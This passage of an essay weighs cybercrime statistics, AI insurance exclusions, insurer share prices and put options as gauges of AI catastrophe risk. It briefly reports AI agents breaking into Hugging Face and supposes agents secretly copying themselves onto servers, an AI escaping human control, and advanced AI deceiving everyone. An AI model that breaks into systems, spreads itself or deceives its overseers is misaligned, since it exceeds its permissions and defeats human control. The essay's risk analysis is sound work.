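Cowen also quoted a forecast by the insurance broker Aon that nearly 20% of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027. He noted that this share does not determine the losses, because those attacks might be unusually expensive. They might also replace older kinds of attack. A criminal who now uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails may have written them by hand last year, and the victims may lose no more than they did then.

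### Could anyone check a forecast of $100 billion?

Cowen wanted estimates that people could compare with the real costs after two or three years. Lukosiute and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this with a world total. Their range is $900 billion wide, so an extra $100 billion would be hard to detect. In 2029, two careful researchers could disagree about whether costs had risen, let alone how much of the rise came from AI.

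The cost of even a single incident can be hard to establish years later. In *Plus Ça Change* (2019), Clayton, who worked on the 2012 study, put the combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 malware outbreaks, at perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a high estimate of $10 billion for WannaCry alone. Clayton also noted that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first reported losses of $255 million from an attack and later cut the figure to $84 million.

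A narrower series with a fixed method is more useful for testing forecasts. The FBI adds up the losses that people, mostly Americans, report to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses reached almost $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). That is about 0.07% of US GDP.

The FBI's figure is certainly far below the full cost. A former head of the centre said that only 10% to 12% of American victims had reported their losses in 2016, and the count excludes most spending on repairs and defence. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the US cost of cybercrime in 2024 at $452.3 billion, 27 times what victims reported to the FBI that year. But if the FBI misses about the same proportion every year, its count can still show how fast losses are growing. That proportion could fall,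 however, if a year of frightening news about AI led more victims to report.

Forecasters have already used this series. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered questions between 19 May and 10 June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. The experts forecast losses in two possible worlds. In one, AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. Their median forecasts were:

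| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The 2031 figures would be about 0.11% and 0.17% of US GDP. For the rapid case, the experts gave a one in four chance of $93 billion or more, which would be about 0.22%.

These forecasts are surprisingly low. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and the median forecast for rapid progress implies growth of about 22% a year from 2025 to 2031. So even if AI overtakes the best human hackers, the typical expert expects losses to grow more slowly than before. Perhaps the experts expect defenders to gain as much from AI as attackers do. They may also have been reluctant to project such fast growth for six more years. Cowen could reasonably cite their answers to support his view that cyber costs will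 be large but bearable.

In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert a 62% chance, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An AI-caused train crash that killed 50 people would count even if it cost far less than $100 billion, so the 70% is not the chance of an economic disaster.

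### What happened in 2026

Nobody can score the 2026 forecasts until the FBI publishes its full-year figure next year. The evidence so far is mostly about software flaws and how quickly attackers use them.

AI has made security flaws much easier to find. CSIS cites a report from Anthropic that large technology companies using Mythos found previously unknown flaws five to ten times as fast as before, and found over 10,000 within a month of the model's release.

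However, nobody can convert a count of flaws into an amount of money lost, because attackers may use one flaw to rob thousands of companies, another to annoy a single website owner, and a third not at all.

Finding flaws before attackers do is mostly good, but it raises the measured cost of cybercrime because engineers have to write the fixes and customers have to install them. Anderson and colleagues reported that each time Google updated the core software on its employees' computers, the restarts alone cost over $1 million in lost work.

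Customers also have less time to install the fixes. CSIS reports that the average gap between the announcement of a flaw and the first working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026.

Individual incidents are small compared with an extra $100 billion a year. The law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid hackers $19 million in 2026, according to CSIS. Even the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 was about 0.001% of world GDP. It would take 67 thefts of that size in a year to reach $100 billion.

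It can also be unclear how much of a loss to attribute to AI. Suppose hackers plan a theft for months and use an AI tool for one step. AI added nothing to the loss if they could have succeeded without it, but arguably added all of it if the tool gave them access they could not have gained otherwise. No accounting rule settles this, so anyone who adds up the "extra" costs of AI has to judge it for every large incident.

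Forecasts of single events avoid some of these problems, because people can agree on whether the event happened. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which combines predictions from many people, gave a 4% chance that a state would carry out a major AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure by July 2026. No such attack happened, but this is only weak evidence for low forecasts over higher ones. Someone who had said 20% would also have expected no attack, and the result favours the 4% forecast by only 0.96 to 0.80, or 1.2 to 1.

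### Dangers that the costs leave out

Total cyber costs can rise while people become safer. Suppose a country loses $50 billion a year to attacks and spends $50 billion on defence, then raises its spending to $80 billion and cuts its losses to $30 billion. The total rises from $100 billion to $110 billion, although attacks do $20 billion less damage. The separate figures for safeguards and remaining damage that Cowen later requested would make this visible.

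Security spending as a share of GDP doesn't show why a country spent more. People may buy protection because they face more attacks or because they are more afraid. Anderson and colleagues give an extreme example. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost at most $500,000 to carry out, and by 2008 the United States had spent over $3 trillion on defence and on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The size of the terrorist threat can't be inferred from that spending.

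Costs also don't reflect weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. In a campaign known as Volt Typhoon, hackers working for the Chinese state gained access to American infrastructure networks and in some cases kept it undetected for up to five years. During that time the victims had no losses to report, though they were in much more danger than before. The same would be true of a company whose AI agents had copied themselves onto its servers undetected.

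Past costs are almost no guide to the worst cyberattacks. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

Other dangers are not cyberattacks. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm would appear in hospitals, and cybersecurity spending might not change. An AI system that escaped human control might break into computers, as the agents in July did, but it might also gain power through access people had willingly given it.

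The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey do not seem to expect cyber losses to rise in proportion to the risk of catastrophe. Their median forecast of the cyber losses the FBI will report for 2031 was 52% higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. Their median probability that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 5% under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress. On these estimates, someone who judged the risk by the FBI's figures alone would underestimate how much faster progress had increased it.

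## Insurance premiums, exclusions and insurers' share prices

Insurance premiums could reflect a disaster that has never occurred, because an insurer has to estimate next year's claims in advance. This seems to give them an advantage as a short-run indicator over the FBI's totals of past losses. However, premiums include more than the claims an insurer expects, and they leave out every loss it refuses to cover.

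### How an insurer sets a premium

To set a premium, an insurer adds its expenses, such as salaries and sales commissions, to the average claim it expects per policy. It then adds a charge for the chance that claims turn out higher than expected. Much of this charge pays for capital, the money that the insurer's owners keep in reserve for bad years. They could invest that money elsewhere, so they want a return on it.

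Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of an AI error that costs it $100,000. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that one firm's error makes no other firm's error more likely. The expected claim is 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 per policy. The insurer expects 100 claims in total, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far the number typically strays from its average) of:

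√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10 claims

The insurer would receive more than 135 claims in fewer than one year in a thousand. It is therefore fairly safe if it holds enough capital for 35 extra claims, or $3.5 million. If its owners want a return of 10% a year, the capital costs $350,000, or $35 per policy.

Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same AI model and the only danger is a fault in that model. The fault has a 1% chance of appearing each year, and it would cost every firm $100,000. Each firm faces the same risk as before, but the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Besides the $10 million it collects for expected claims, it needs $990 million in capital, which costs $99 million a year, or $9,900 per policy.

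| Part of the premium | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expenses | $250 | $250 |
| Charge for capital | $35 | $9,900 |
| Total | $1,285 | $11,150 |

Few firms would pay $11,150 a year to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100,000. Selling four times as many policies would reduce the capital needed for each one if losses were independent, because the standard deviation of total losses would only double. It does not help when the policies share a fault, because the possible loss also quadruples, to $4 billion. Insurers can pass some of this risk on to reinsurers, which insure insurers, but only if the reinsurers have not taken on the same risk from others.

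Real insurers also have to guess the 1%. If their experts' estimates run from 0.5% to 3%, a cautious insurer charges extra in case the high estimate is right. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, concluded that uncertainty about generative AI could add to premiums in this way and make cover hard for small businesses to afford.

### What a premium leaves out

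Premiums are still useful for some comparisons. If an insurer raises its price for identical cover, it probably expects more claims or has become less sure of its estimate. If it gives a discount to firms that restrict what their AI agents can do, it presumably believes the restrictions work.

Working backwards from a premium to a probability is much harder. Someone who saw the $11,150 premium and assumed that the expected claim made up the same share of it as in the independent case would infer an expected claim of about $8,700, and so a probability of almost 9% instead of 1%.

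Policy limits cause the opposite error, making premiums understate the risk of very large losses. Under a policy with a $25 million limit, a 1% chance of a $25 million loss and a 1% chance of a $25 billion loss both produce an expected claim of $250,000, because the insurer pays at most $25 million. The premium could be the same even though one loss is a thousand times larger.

An insurer can also fail, so a low premium may be the price of cover that the insurer cannot pay in full. If the insurer in the shared-fault example had kept only the $3.5 million of capital that it needed for independent errors, it would have $13.5 million to divide among 10,000 firms, and each would receive $1,350 of the $100,000 it was owed.

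People who hold no policy may get nothing. A firm's liability insurance pays them only if the firm is legally responsible for the harm, and only up to the policy's limit. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026) reports that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when the agents broke in. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed. Other harms are too diffuse for anyone to claim. In EconoFact's *Managing AI Risks* (2026), Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, gives the example of AI-generated disinformation, where nobody can easily establish who suffered, how badly, or whether AI wrote the text.

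Insurance against human extinction has no price because nobody has a reason to buy it, as no one would be left to pay or collect a claim. Insurers might also be unable to pay after a smaller catastrophe, because they keep their reserves largely in bonds and other investments, which could lose much of their value just as the claims arrived.

### Exclusions and new cover in 2025 and 2026

For years, insurers paid AI-related claims under ordinary business policies because those policies didn't exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). About twenty years ago, insurers discovered that they were accidentally covering hacking losses in the same way. They excluded those losses from ordinary policies and began selling separate cyber insurance.

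Many American insurers have now taken the first of these steps for AI, or prepared to take it. The data company Verisk owns the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that most American liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes:

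- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when they arise from generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with a firm's products and completed work.

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create "content or responses", including code. A chatbot that gives a customer bad advice and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would both fit this definition.

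The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a firm could lose its cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. CSIS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W. R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax among them. It also cites a report in The Information that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

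However, insurers that have permission to exclude AI do not necessarily do so. AIG says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. In July Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Wolff said in April that most insurers had not excluded AI and had received few claims related to it. CSIS's word "retreat" therefore better describes what many insurers may do at the next renewals than what they have already done.

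CSIS also overstates its case with a table that sets 14 AI dangers against eight kinds of business insurance. The table marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded, and CSIS presents it as showing insurers' retreat. But the Geneva Association adapted the table from a 2023 Aon document, which predates the new exclusions. Many of the combinations also pair a danger with insurance that isn't meant to cover it, such as product recalls with employment insurance.

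A small market for explicit AI cover has grown. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla, a specialist backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million per customer for errors and false statements by AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million if the customer's AI agents pass its safety tests. In January 2026, Testudo began covering lawsuits over generative AI, and in June CFC added AI cover to seven of its products. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI into their main business policies, while American ones concentrate on exclusions.

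These limits are small for the companies that build the models. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 products, older kinds of policy and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, they claimed to cover the threat in 53% of cases, excluded it in 20% and were unclear in the rest. The researchers relied largely on public marketing, so they treated the 53% as an upper bound. They found many offers of cover for a model's false statements, but no product that would absorb the combined losses if one widely used model failed thousands of customers at once.

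### High risk, unknown risk or missing data?

An insurer might exclude AI risks because it thinks AI is very dangerous, because it has no idea how dangerous AI is, or because it suspects that its customers know and will not say. These reasons have different implications for using exclusions as an indicator, but outsiders cannot tell from an exclusion alone which one applies.

The total number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, which sells cover against such lawsuits. AIG told regulators that claims would probably increase over time. But the number of lawsuits grew from a very low base, and a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal said that most of them concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. More lawsuits of this kind would cost insurers money without making a catastrophe more likely.

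Insurers also tend to charge a high price for a risk they know is high. They cover teenage drivers, for example, who have many accidents, and charge them more. When insurers refuse to cover a whole category of risk, it is more often because they are not confident they can price it than because they know the risk is high.

The usual test of whether private insurers can cover a risk is a list of nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. For instance, the insurer should be able to estimate how often losses occur and how large they usually are, and the largest possible loss should not ruin it. The Geneva Association found that generative AI did worst on the criteria for maximum possible loss, average loss, and how much customers know that insurers do not.

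The shared-fault example shows why the maximum loss matters. The average loss is hard to estimate because insurers have few past claims, but CSIS exaggerates this problem by grouping different risks together. It says that one kind of failure, a system confidently generating false content, has cost anything from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misled a customer to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But Anthropic's case was about copying books, and another of CSIS's examples, a $25 million theft from the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud by criminals who used fake video. An insurer would price these risks separately, as it does fires and car crashes.

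Insurers often know less than their customers about how risky those customers are, and this can shrink a market even when the average risk is modest. Suppose half of firms use AI carefully and have expected claims of $500 a year, while the other half are careless and have expected claims of $1,500. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone at least $1,000. Careful firms may then decide the cover is not worth buying, and once they leave, the insurer must charge $1,500. Economists call this adverse selection. Insurers also face moral hazard, which means that people take less care once someone else will pay for their mistakes.

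Insurers seem to know very little about AI risks. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, the organisers reported that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks at all.

CSIS considers this lack of information the most basic problem and recommends a national database of AI incidents, along with licensed organisations to check how firms use AI. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed checkers, sponsored the paper, which is a reason for some caution about the second recommendation. The database has broader support. Wolff and the law professor Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers make good regulators, but they too want regulators to require standardised incident data.

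A database would help most with ordinary errors, because there would be many to count, but it could not supply a frequency for a failure that has never happened. Leung and colleagues also cite a companion study of 3,054 recorded AI incidents, which found little connection between how often a problem occurs and how many insurance products cover it. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the study recorded no such incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem.

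Some insurers may simply want to sell AI cover separately, as they did with cyber insurance. Lam argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who is unsure about AI and cannot exclude it might refuse the customer altogether. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will probably develop.

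Missing data and the danger of shared failures explain the exclusions better than a confident belief among insurers that AI is very dangerous. The timing also fits this explanation. The standard exclusions took effect six months before the Hugging Face break-in, and on 10 July, eleven days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting new ones for AI agents. The spread of exclusions is therefore only weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is not reassuring either, because insurers are declining to estimate the losses people worry about.

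### Cowen's test of insurers' shares

On 4 September 2026, in *How are the market valuations for the U.S: insurers doing?*, Cowen shared figures that the AI model GPT Pro had gathered on two funds that hold shares of American insurers. Excluding dividends, one rose 12.0% and the other 14.1% between 1 May and 3 September, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 7.3%. Cowen asked whether any market prices reflected "a realistic chance of very bad outcomes from advanced AI".

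The test has some logic because insurers pay when things go wrong. Investors who expected a wave of AI disasters should want to pay less for insurers' shares. Silent cover increases insurers' exposure. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports AIUC's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from policies that were never designed to cover them. AIUC benefits if firms come to distrust their ordinary policies. But even if the true share is much lower, a sudden rise in claims would hurt insurers that had not yet excluded AI. Investors apparently did not expect such a rise soon, which fits Cowen's view that the ordinary costs of AI will be bearable.

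The figures are much harder to interpret as evidence about very bad outcomes. If investors expect exclusions to hold, they can believe that AI will do enormous damage and still buy insurers' shares, because the losses will fall on someone else. Frightened firms may even buy more insurance at higher prices. Insurers' shares also respond to interest rates, because insurers earn a large part of their income by investing premiums, mostly in bonds. A quiet storm season can raise their profits. The fund that rose by 12.0% includes life insurers, which have little to do with liability for AI. Any of these factors could move a group of shares several percentage points away from the wider market in four months, and Cowen's comparison does not separate them.

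The period is also wrong for testing how investors reacted to the break-in. It begins more than two months earlier, so a rise in May or June could hide a fall in late July. A better test would compare insurers with one another in the days after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Leung and colleagues mention that analysts at Evercore ISI had named Chubb, AIG, Zurich, AXA XL and Allianz as the insurers most exposed to AI. If those companies' shares fell while other insurers' shares held steady, investors were probably worried about AI claims.

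Even that comparison would not reveal a small chance of disaster. Suppose investors decided over the summer that there was a 2% chance AI would make insurers' shares worthless. They would pay about 2% less for the shares, and a fund that would otherwise have risen by 14.3% would rise by 12.0%. Nobody could distinguish this difference from the effects of other influences. Shareholders also cannot lose more than they invested, so a given chance of a disaster that bankrupted every insurer would lower today's share prices by the same amount whether the disaster cost society $5 trillion or $50 trillion.

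### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Private insurers have refused to cover catastrophes before, and governments have sometimes stepped in. Britain helped set up a pool for terrorism insurance in 1993 after IRA bombs in London. The United States created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. The closest precedent for AI is nuclear power, where a severe accident is very unlikely but could cost far more than any insurer can pay.

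*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recounts that American electricity companies in the 1950s largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy private insurance and promised federal money for damage beyond what that insurance covered. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) puts the original private coverage at $50 million to $65 million. The government added $500 million, and the law capped total liability for one accident at about $560 million.

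Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. After a serious accident at any plant, every operator must now contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. These contributions and private insurance together make roughly $16 billion available. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry, whereas CSIS writes that the federal government stands behind the industry's layers. The difference matters to victims because Congress has promised to consider further help if damage exceeds the cap but has not committed to an amount.

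The cap removed the worst accidents from the price of insurance. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. An insurer that pays at most $60 million has an expected claim of only $600:

0.00001 × $60 million = $600

If the operator made such an accident half as likely, society's expected loss would fall by $250,000 a year, but the insurer's expected claim would fall by only $300. If the possible damage grew to $500 billion, the expected claim would not change. The figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the damage is far above the limit.

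Nuclear premiums can still show which plants insurers consider safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers put considerable effort into pricing each site's risk and have made a profit. Profit is weaker evidence that they have judged the rarest accidents correctly, because no American accident has used up even the private layer of insurance. An insurer could badly underprice an event expected once in 10,000 years and still make money for decades.

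Under the industry's shared layer, each operator has to pay for an accident at someone else's plant, so it has a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But its contribution does not depend on who caused the accident, so a careful operator gets no discount.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, AIUC and its co-authors suggest covering the most extreme AI risks, including loss of control, through a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, catastrophe bonds or government support. Investors in a catastrophe bond lend money that they lose if a specified disaster occurs. According to CSIS, the report outlines a layer of private insurance of about $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

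An AI scheme would be harder to run than the nuclear one. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, while thousands of companies have built the same few AI models into their products. Leung and colleagues note that there is no agreed trigger for an AI catastrophe bond. A model might go offline for a day and cost customers little, or keep running with a hidden fault and cost them a great deal.

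If such a scheme were created, its prices would be more informative than today's premiums about losses up to its limit. If that limit were $30 billion, for example, they could help show whether insurers thought a $20 billion failure was becoming more likely. But they would be the same whether the worst possible outcome was a $100 billion loss or human extinction.

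## Should people who fear catastrophe bet against the market?

Cowen thinks people who fear an AI catastrophe should buy protection against a fall in share prices, which anyone with a brokerage account can do. He suspects that those who hold nothing that would gain from a disaster do not fully believe in one.

His advice has become more cautious. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, a Marginal Revolution post from October 2024, he suggested that worried people short some markets or "go long volatility", which means buying assets that gain when prices swing widely. They could then spend the profits relieving suffering in Somalia for the few years before the world ended. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, posted there in August 2026, he told them to keep most of their money invested and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options.

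A put option is a contract that pays when the price of an asset falls below an agreed level before an agreed date. Cowen recommends puts that are far "out of the money", meaning the agreed level is well below today's price. These are cheap because they pay only after a very large fall. The buyer can lose no more than the purchase price, whereas a short seller's loss grows as long as the price rises. Cowen thinks that many, perhaps almost all, bad scenarios include a stage when things have visibly gone wrong but people are still alive to collect. If nothing happens, the buyer can think of the puts as a "mistaken insurance policy".

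### What a put pays in four outcomes

Suppose a worried person has $200,000 in savings, and a one-year put that pays for any fall in the market beyond 40% costs 0.5% of the value of the shares it covers. The person could then cover $1 million of shares for $5,000. If the market fell by 60%, the put would pay for the last 20 percentage points, which is 20% of $1 million, or $200,000. The put's price here is only illustrative.

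The table shows what the person would have after a year under each of three strategies. The short seller keeps the $200,000 in cash and sells short shares worth the same amount.

| Outcome | Shares only | Shares plus $5,000 of puts | Cash plus a $200,000 short sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom (shares rise 50%) | $300,000 | $292,500 | $100,000 |
| Ordinary growth (shares rise 7%) | $214,000 | $208,650 | $186,000 |
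| Slow, visible deterioration (shares fall 60%) | $80,000 | $278,000 | $320,000 |
| Sudden extinction | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless |

The short seller loses half the savings in a boom, and would lose everything if shares doubled. The put buyer loses only a few thousand dollars. So Cowen's 2026 advice is much better than telling people to short the market.

The puts are worth buying when:

probability of visible deterioration × payoff × value of a dollar then > premium

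If a dollar after the crash is as useful as a dollar today, puts that cost $5,000 and pay $200,000 break even when the chance of such a crash within the year is $5,000 ÷ $200,000 = 2.5%. People who have just lost most of their savings usually need money more, and if each dollar is three times as useful to them, the break-even chance falls to about 0.8%. But if shops are empty and banks are closed, a dollar might be only half as useful as today, and the break-even chance would rise to 5%.

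The formula leaves out the probability of sudden extinction because nobody could use the put's payout afterward. Suppose one person gives sudden extinction a 20% chance this year and a visible crash a 1% chance. On average, that person would get back $2,000 from $5,000 of puts. Another person, who gives extinction a 1% chance and a visible crash a 4% chance, would get back $8,000. If a dollar stays as valuable as it is now, the second person should buy the puts and the first should not, even though the first is more worried about catastrophe.

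### Why worried people mostly buy shares

The science writer Tom Chivers told Cowen that his median expectation was an enormous economic boom, so shorting the market would be a terrible idea. He also saw a real chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Chivers is right that shorting would not pay off in either case, which is a good reason not to do it. Cowen answered that people who buy puts can stay invested for the boom and cash in at the intermediate stage before everyone dies. This works only if that stage is likely enough. Chivers left that stage out, and Cowen did not give a probability for it, although he had been asking everyone else for numbers.

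Yglesias makes a similar point about safety advocates in general. He reports that some prominent ones recommend buying large amounts of out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which pay off only if the market rises sharply. For an investor, he argues, the opposite of the safety advocates' view is that AI is a bubble. He admits it is a little embarrassing for them that their view is so hard to distinguish from optimism.

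Cowen dismisses buying shares as "easy bets", because someone who is completely wrong about AI still earns a normal return on them. That is fair for an index fund, but out-of-the-money calls expire worthless without a boom, just as Cowen's puts do without a crash. Someone who spends thousands of dollars a year on such calls is making a costly bet that AI will become extremely powerful. Buying them does not show whether that person also thinks AI will be dangerous.

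A standard model of investment leads to the same separation between fear of extinction and the choice of shares. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints part of an analysis from the blog Model Thinking, in which an investor divides money among a safe bond, an AI share and another share. In the simplest version, with one risky share and an investor with a standard, moderate dislike of risk, the best proportion to hold in that share is its extra return over the bond divided by the square of its volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return). With an extra return of 5% and volatility of 25%:

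0.05 ÷ 0.25² = 0.8

The investor should hold 80% in shares with or without a yearly chance of sudden extinction, because extinction would affect shares and bonds alike. But the investor should spend more if there is such a risk. Someone in this model who would otherwise spend 2% of their savings each year should spend 5% if they see a 3% chance of extinction each year. Worried people might therefore save less for retirement while still holding a normal mix of shares and bonds.

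But the model assumes that the average return and volatility of shares stay the same until the end. That rules out the visible crash Cowen has in mind, so the model is a good reply to "short the market" but has little bearing on his puts.

Shares might also rise during the bad stage. Companies run largely by AI systems might become more profitable while people lost control of them, and some worried people expect a catastrophe because large profits will drive AI companies to race one another. A put on the whole market could therefore expire worthless even if everyone could see things getting worse. So the probability in the formula must be the chance of a market crash, which is lower than the chance of serious trouble.

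### The problem of timing

Puts also expire. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of a visible AI disaster, equally likely to come in any year from 4 to 20 years from now. That is about 0.6% a year, far below the break-even chance of 2.5%. Buying the puts throughout those 16 years would cost up to $80,000 for a 10% chance of $200,000, which is worth $20,000 on average. The plan makes sense only if a dollar would be about four times as useful after the crash as before it.

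Even a correct prediction can fail to pay. If the market fell by 15% a year for five years, it would lose about 56% of its value. But someone who bought a new one-year put each January, covering falls beyond 40%, would probably collect nothing, because no single year's fall would be large enough. A five-year put would pay, but it costs more.

Volatility funds, the other kind of investment that Cowen mentioned in 2024, have a similar problem because they hold contracts that usually lose value in calm periods. One well-known fund lost about 90% in around five years, and the panic at the start of Covid only raised it to where it had been about three and a half years earlier.

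Cowen lists "I don't know when the world is going to end" among the answers he considers wrong, but doesn't explain why. Presumably he would say that people can buy puts with different expiry dates. In August he also wrote that people who say markets are bad at pricing long-term risks have all the more reason to buy puts. That follows if the mispricing makes puts too cheap. But puts on the American market have historically tended to cost more than they paid back, because their sellers, like insurers, charge for the risk of one very large loss.

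The timing excuse is much weaker for people who expect trouble soon. For someone who sees a 10% chance of a visible, market-crashing disaster within two years, the risk averages 5% per year, twice the break-even figure. If that person has savings and understands options, Cowen can fairly ask why they haven't bought any.

### Would a trader be paid for being right?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, argued in 2023 that a trader could know for certain that AI would kill everyone and still be unable to profit. Traders profit from foresight when other people later see what they saw and prices move while there is still time to spend the winnings. His example was Wei Dai, a computer engineer who reported large profits from the early days of Covid after guessing that people would soon notice the virus and that put options would rise in price.

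Yudkowsky doubts that AI extinction would offer such a moment. Even if an infallible source told a trader that everyone would be dead in 2030, he argues, the trader couldn't profit over the next two years unless many other traders came to believe it in that time, which he does not expect. Professionals have a further reason not to bet on extinction, because they would die before being paid if they were right, and would be embarrassed and lose their jobs if they were wrong. Yudkowsky thinks that even a week before the end, the few bond traders who understood the danger would take their holidays early to be with their families instead of trading.

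This is a good explanation of why someone convinced of the danger might sensibly do nothing, but it depends on investors failing to recognise that danger until it is too late. If AI first caused wars or terrorist attacks, prices could fall well before any extinction, and Wei Dai's trade would work again.

Cowen's October 2024 post contains an answer, though it was not addressed to Yudkowsky. At a conference in Berkeley, several worried people had insisted to Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise because an advanced AI would deceive everyone. He objected that they were predicting that their own ideas would fail. If markets never fall in advance, then neither events nor further arguments will have persuaded the "marginal investors" whose trades move prices. He asked why anyone should hold a view today if another twenty years of evidence would not persuade anybody else.

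His objection is incomplete, because investors who are persuaded of the danger may still not sell. Suppose they come to believe there is a 10% chance of sudden extinction, but also that companies will be worth 20% more if people survive. A share is then worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as much as before, so its price rises even though investors are more afraid. Something like this may have happened in the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in alarmed many people and the American market still rose.

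The question about persuasion is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky accepts that most people will not be convinced in time, so he has to explain why so many informed people have heard his arguments and rejected them. But their disagreement would be just as serious a problem for him if there were no stock market.

### The losses at Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued with Cowen about AI risk in 2023, has bet far more on his beliefs about AI than almost anyone. In 2024 he founded Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests on the view that AI will drive the world's markets over the next decade. Buchwald (2026) reported for CNN that Aschenbrenner turned hundreds of millions of dollars into tens of billions in roughly two years (*Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*). The fund borrowed money to buy more shares, which increased both its gains and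 its losses.

In July 2026 AI shares fell. The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called* describes a fund that bet on AI infrastructure and against software companies, and lost both bets. Its lenders demanded more cash, and it had to sell most of its publicly traded shares to a rival, Citadel. Buchwald reports that many of the shares were sold at a steep discount. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, the sale came just before the market recovered.

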